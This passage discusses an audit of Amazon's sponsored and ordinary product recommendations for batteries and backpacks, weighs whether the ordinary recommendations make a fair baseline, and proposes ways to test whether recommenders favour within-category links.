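| Backpacks | other companies | 34 | 52 |

The difference is largest for sponsored recommendations of batteries. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), which discusses the same data, counts only 17 Amazon batteries, or 0.3% of the total. The averages in the table imply that these 17 received about 16% of all sponsored recommendations for batteries, but only about 1.3% of the ordinary ones.

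Product quality and popularity don't seem to explain the difference. After adjusting for customer ratings, number of reviews and seller characteristics, Dash and colleagues estimated that an Amazon backpack received about 17% fewer ordinary recommendations than a comparable backpack from another company, but twice as many sponsored ones. They used the ordinary recommendations as an unbiased baseline. This is debatable, because sponsored placement can increase views and sales, which then affect the ordinary recommendations. The audit describes this possible feedback but doesn't measure it.

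The groups here are brands with different owners, and a commercial interest may explain why one gets more exposure. A link predictor that favours products of the same type raises a different problem. The ordinary recommendations also came from products viewed in the same session, not products bought together. Each dataset covered a single product category, so it contains no links between categories to compare with links within them.

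None of these audits measures whether a working recommender favours within-category citation or co-purchase links over cross-category ones. Researchers could extend Dash and colleagues' method to measure this by following "also bought" recommendations across categories and comparing them with actual purchases. To show that the recommender changed the network, they would also need purchases from before its introduction, or from customers randomly assigned different recommendations.
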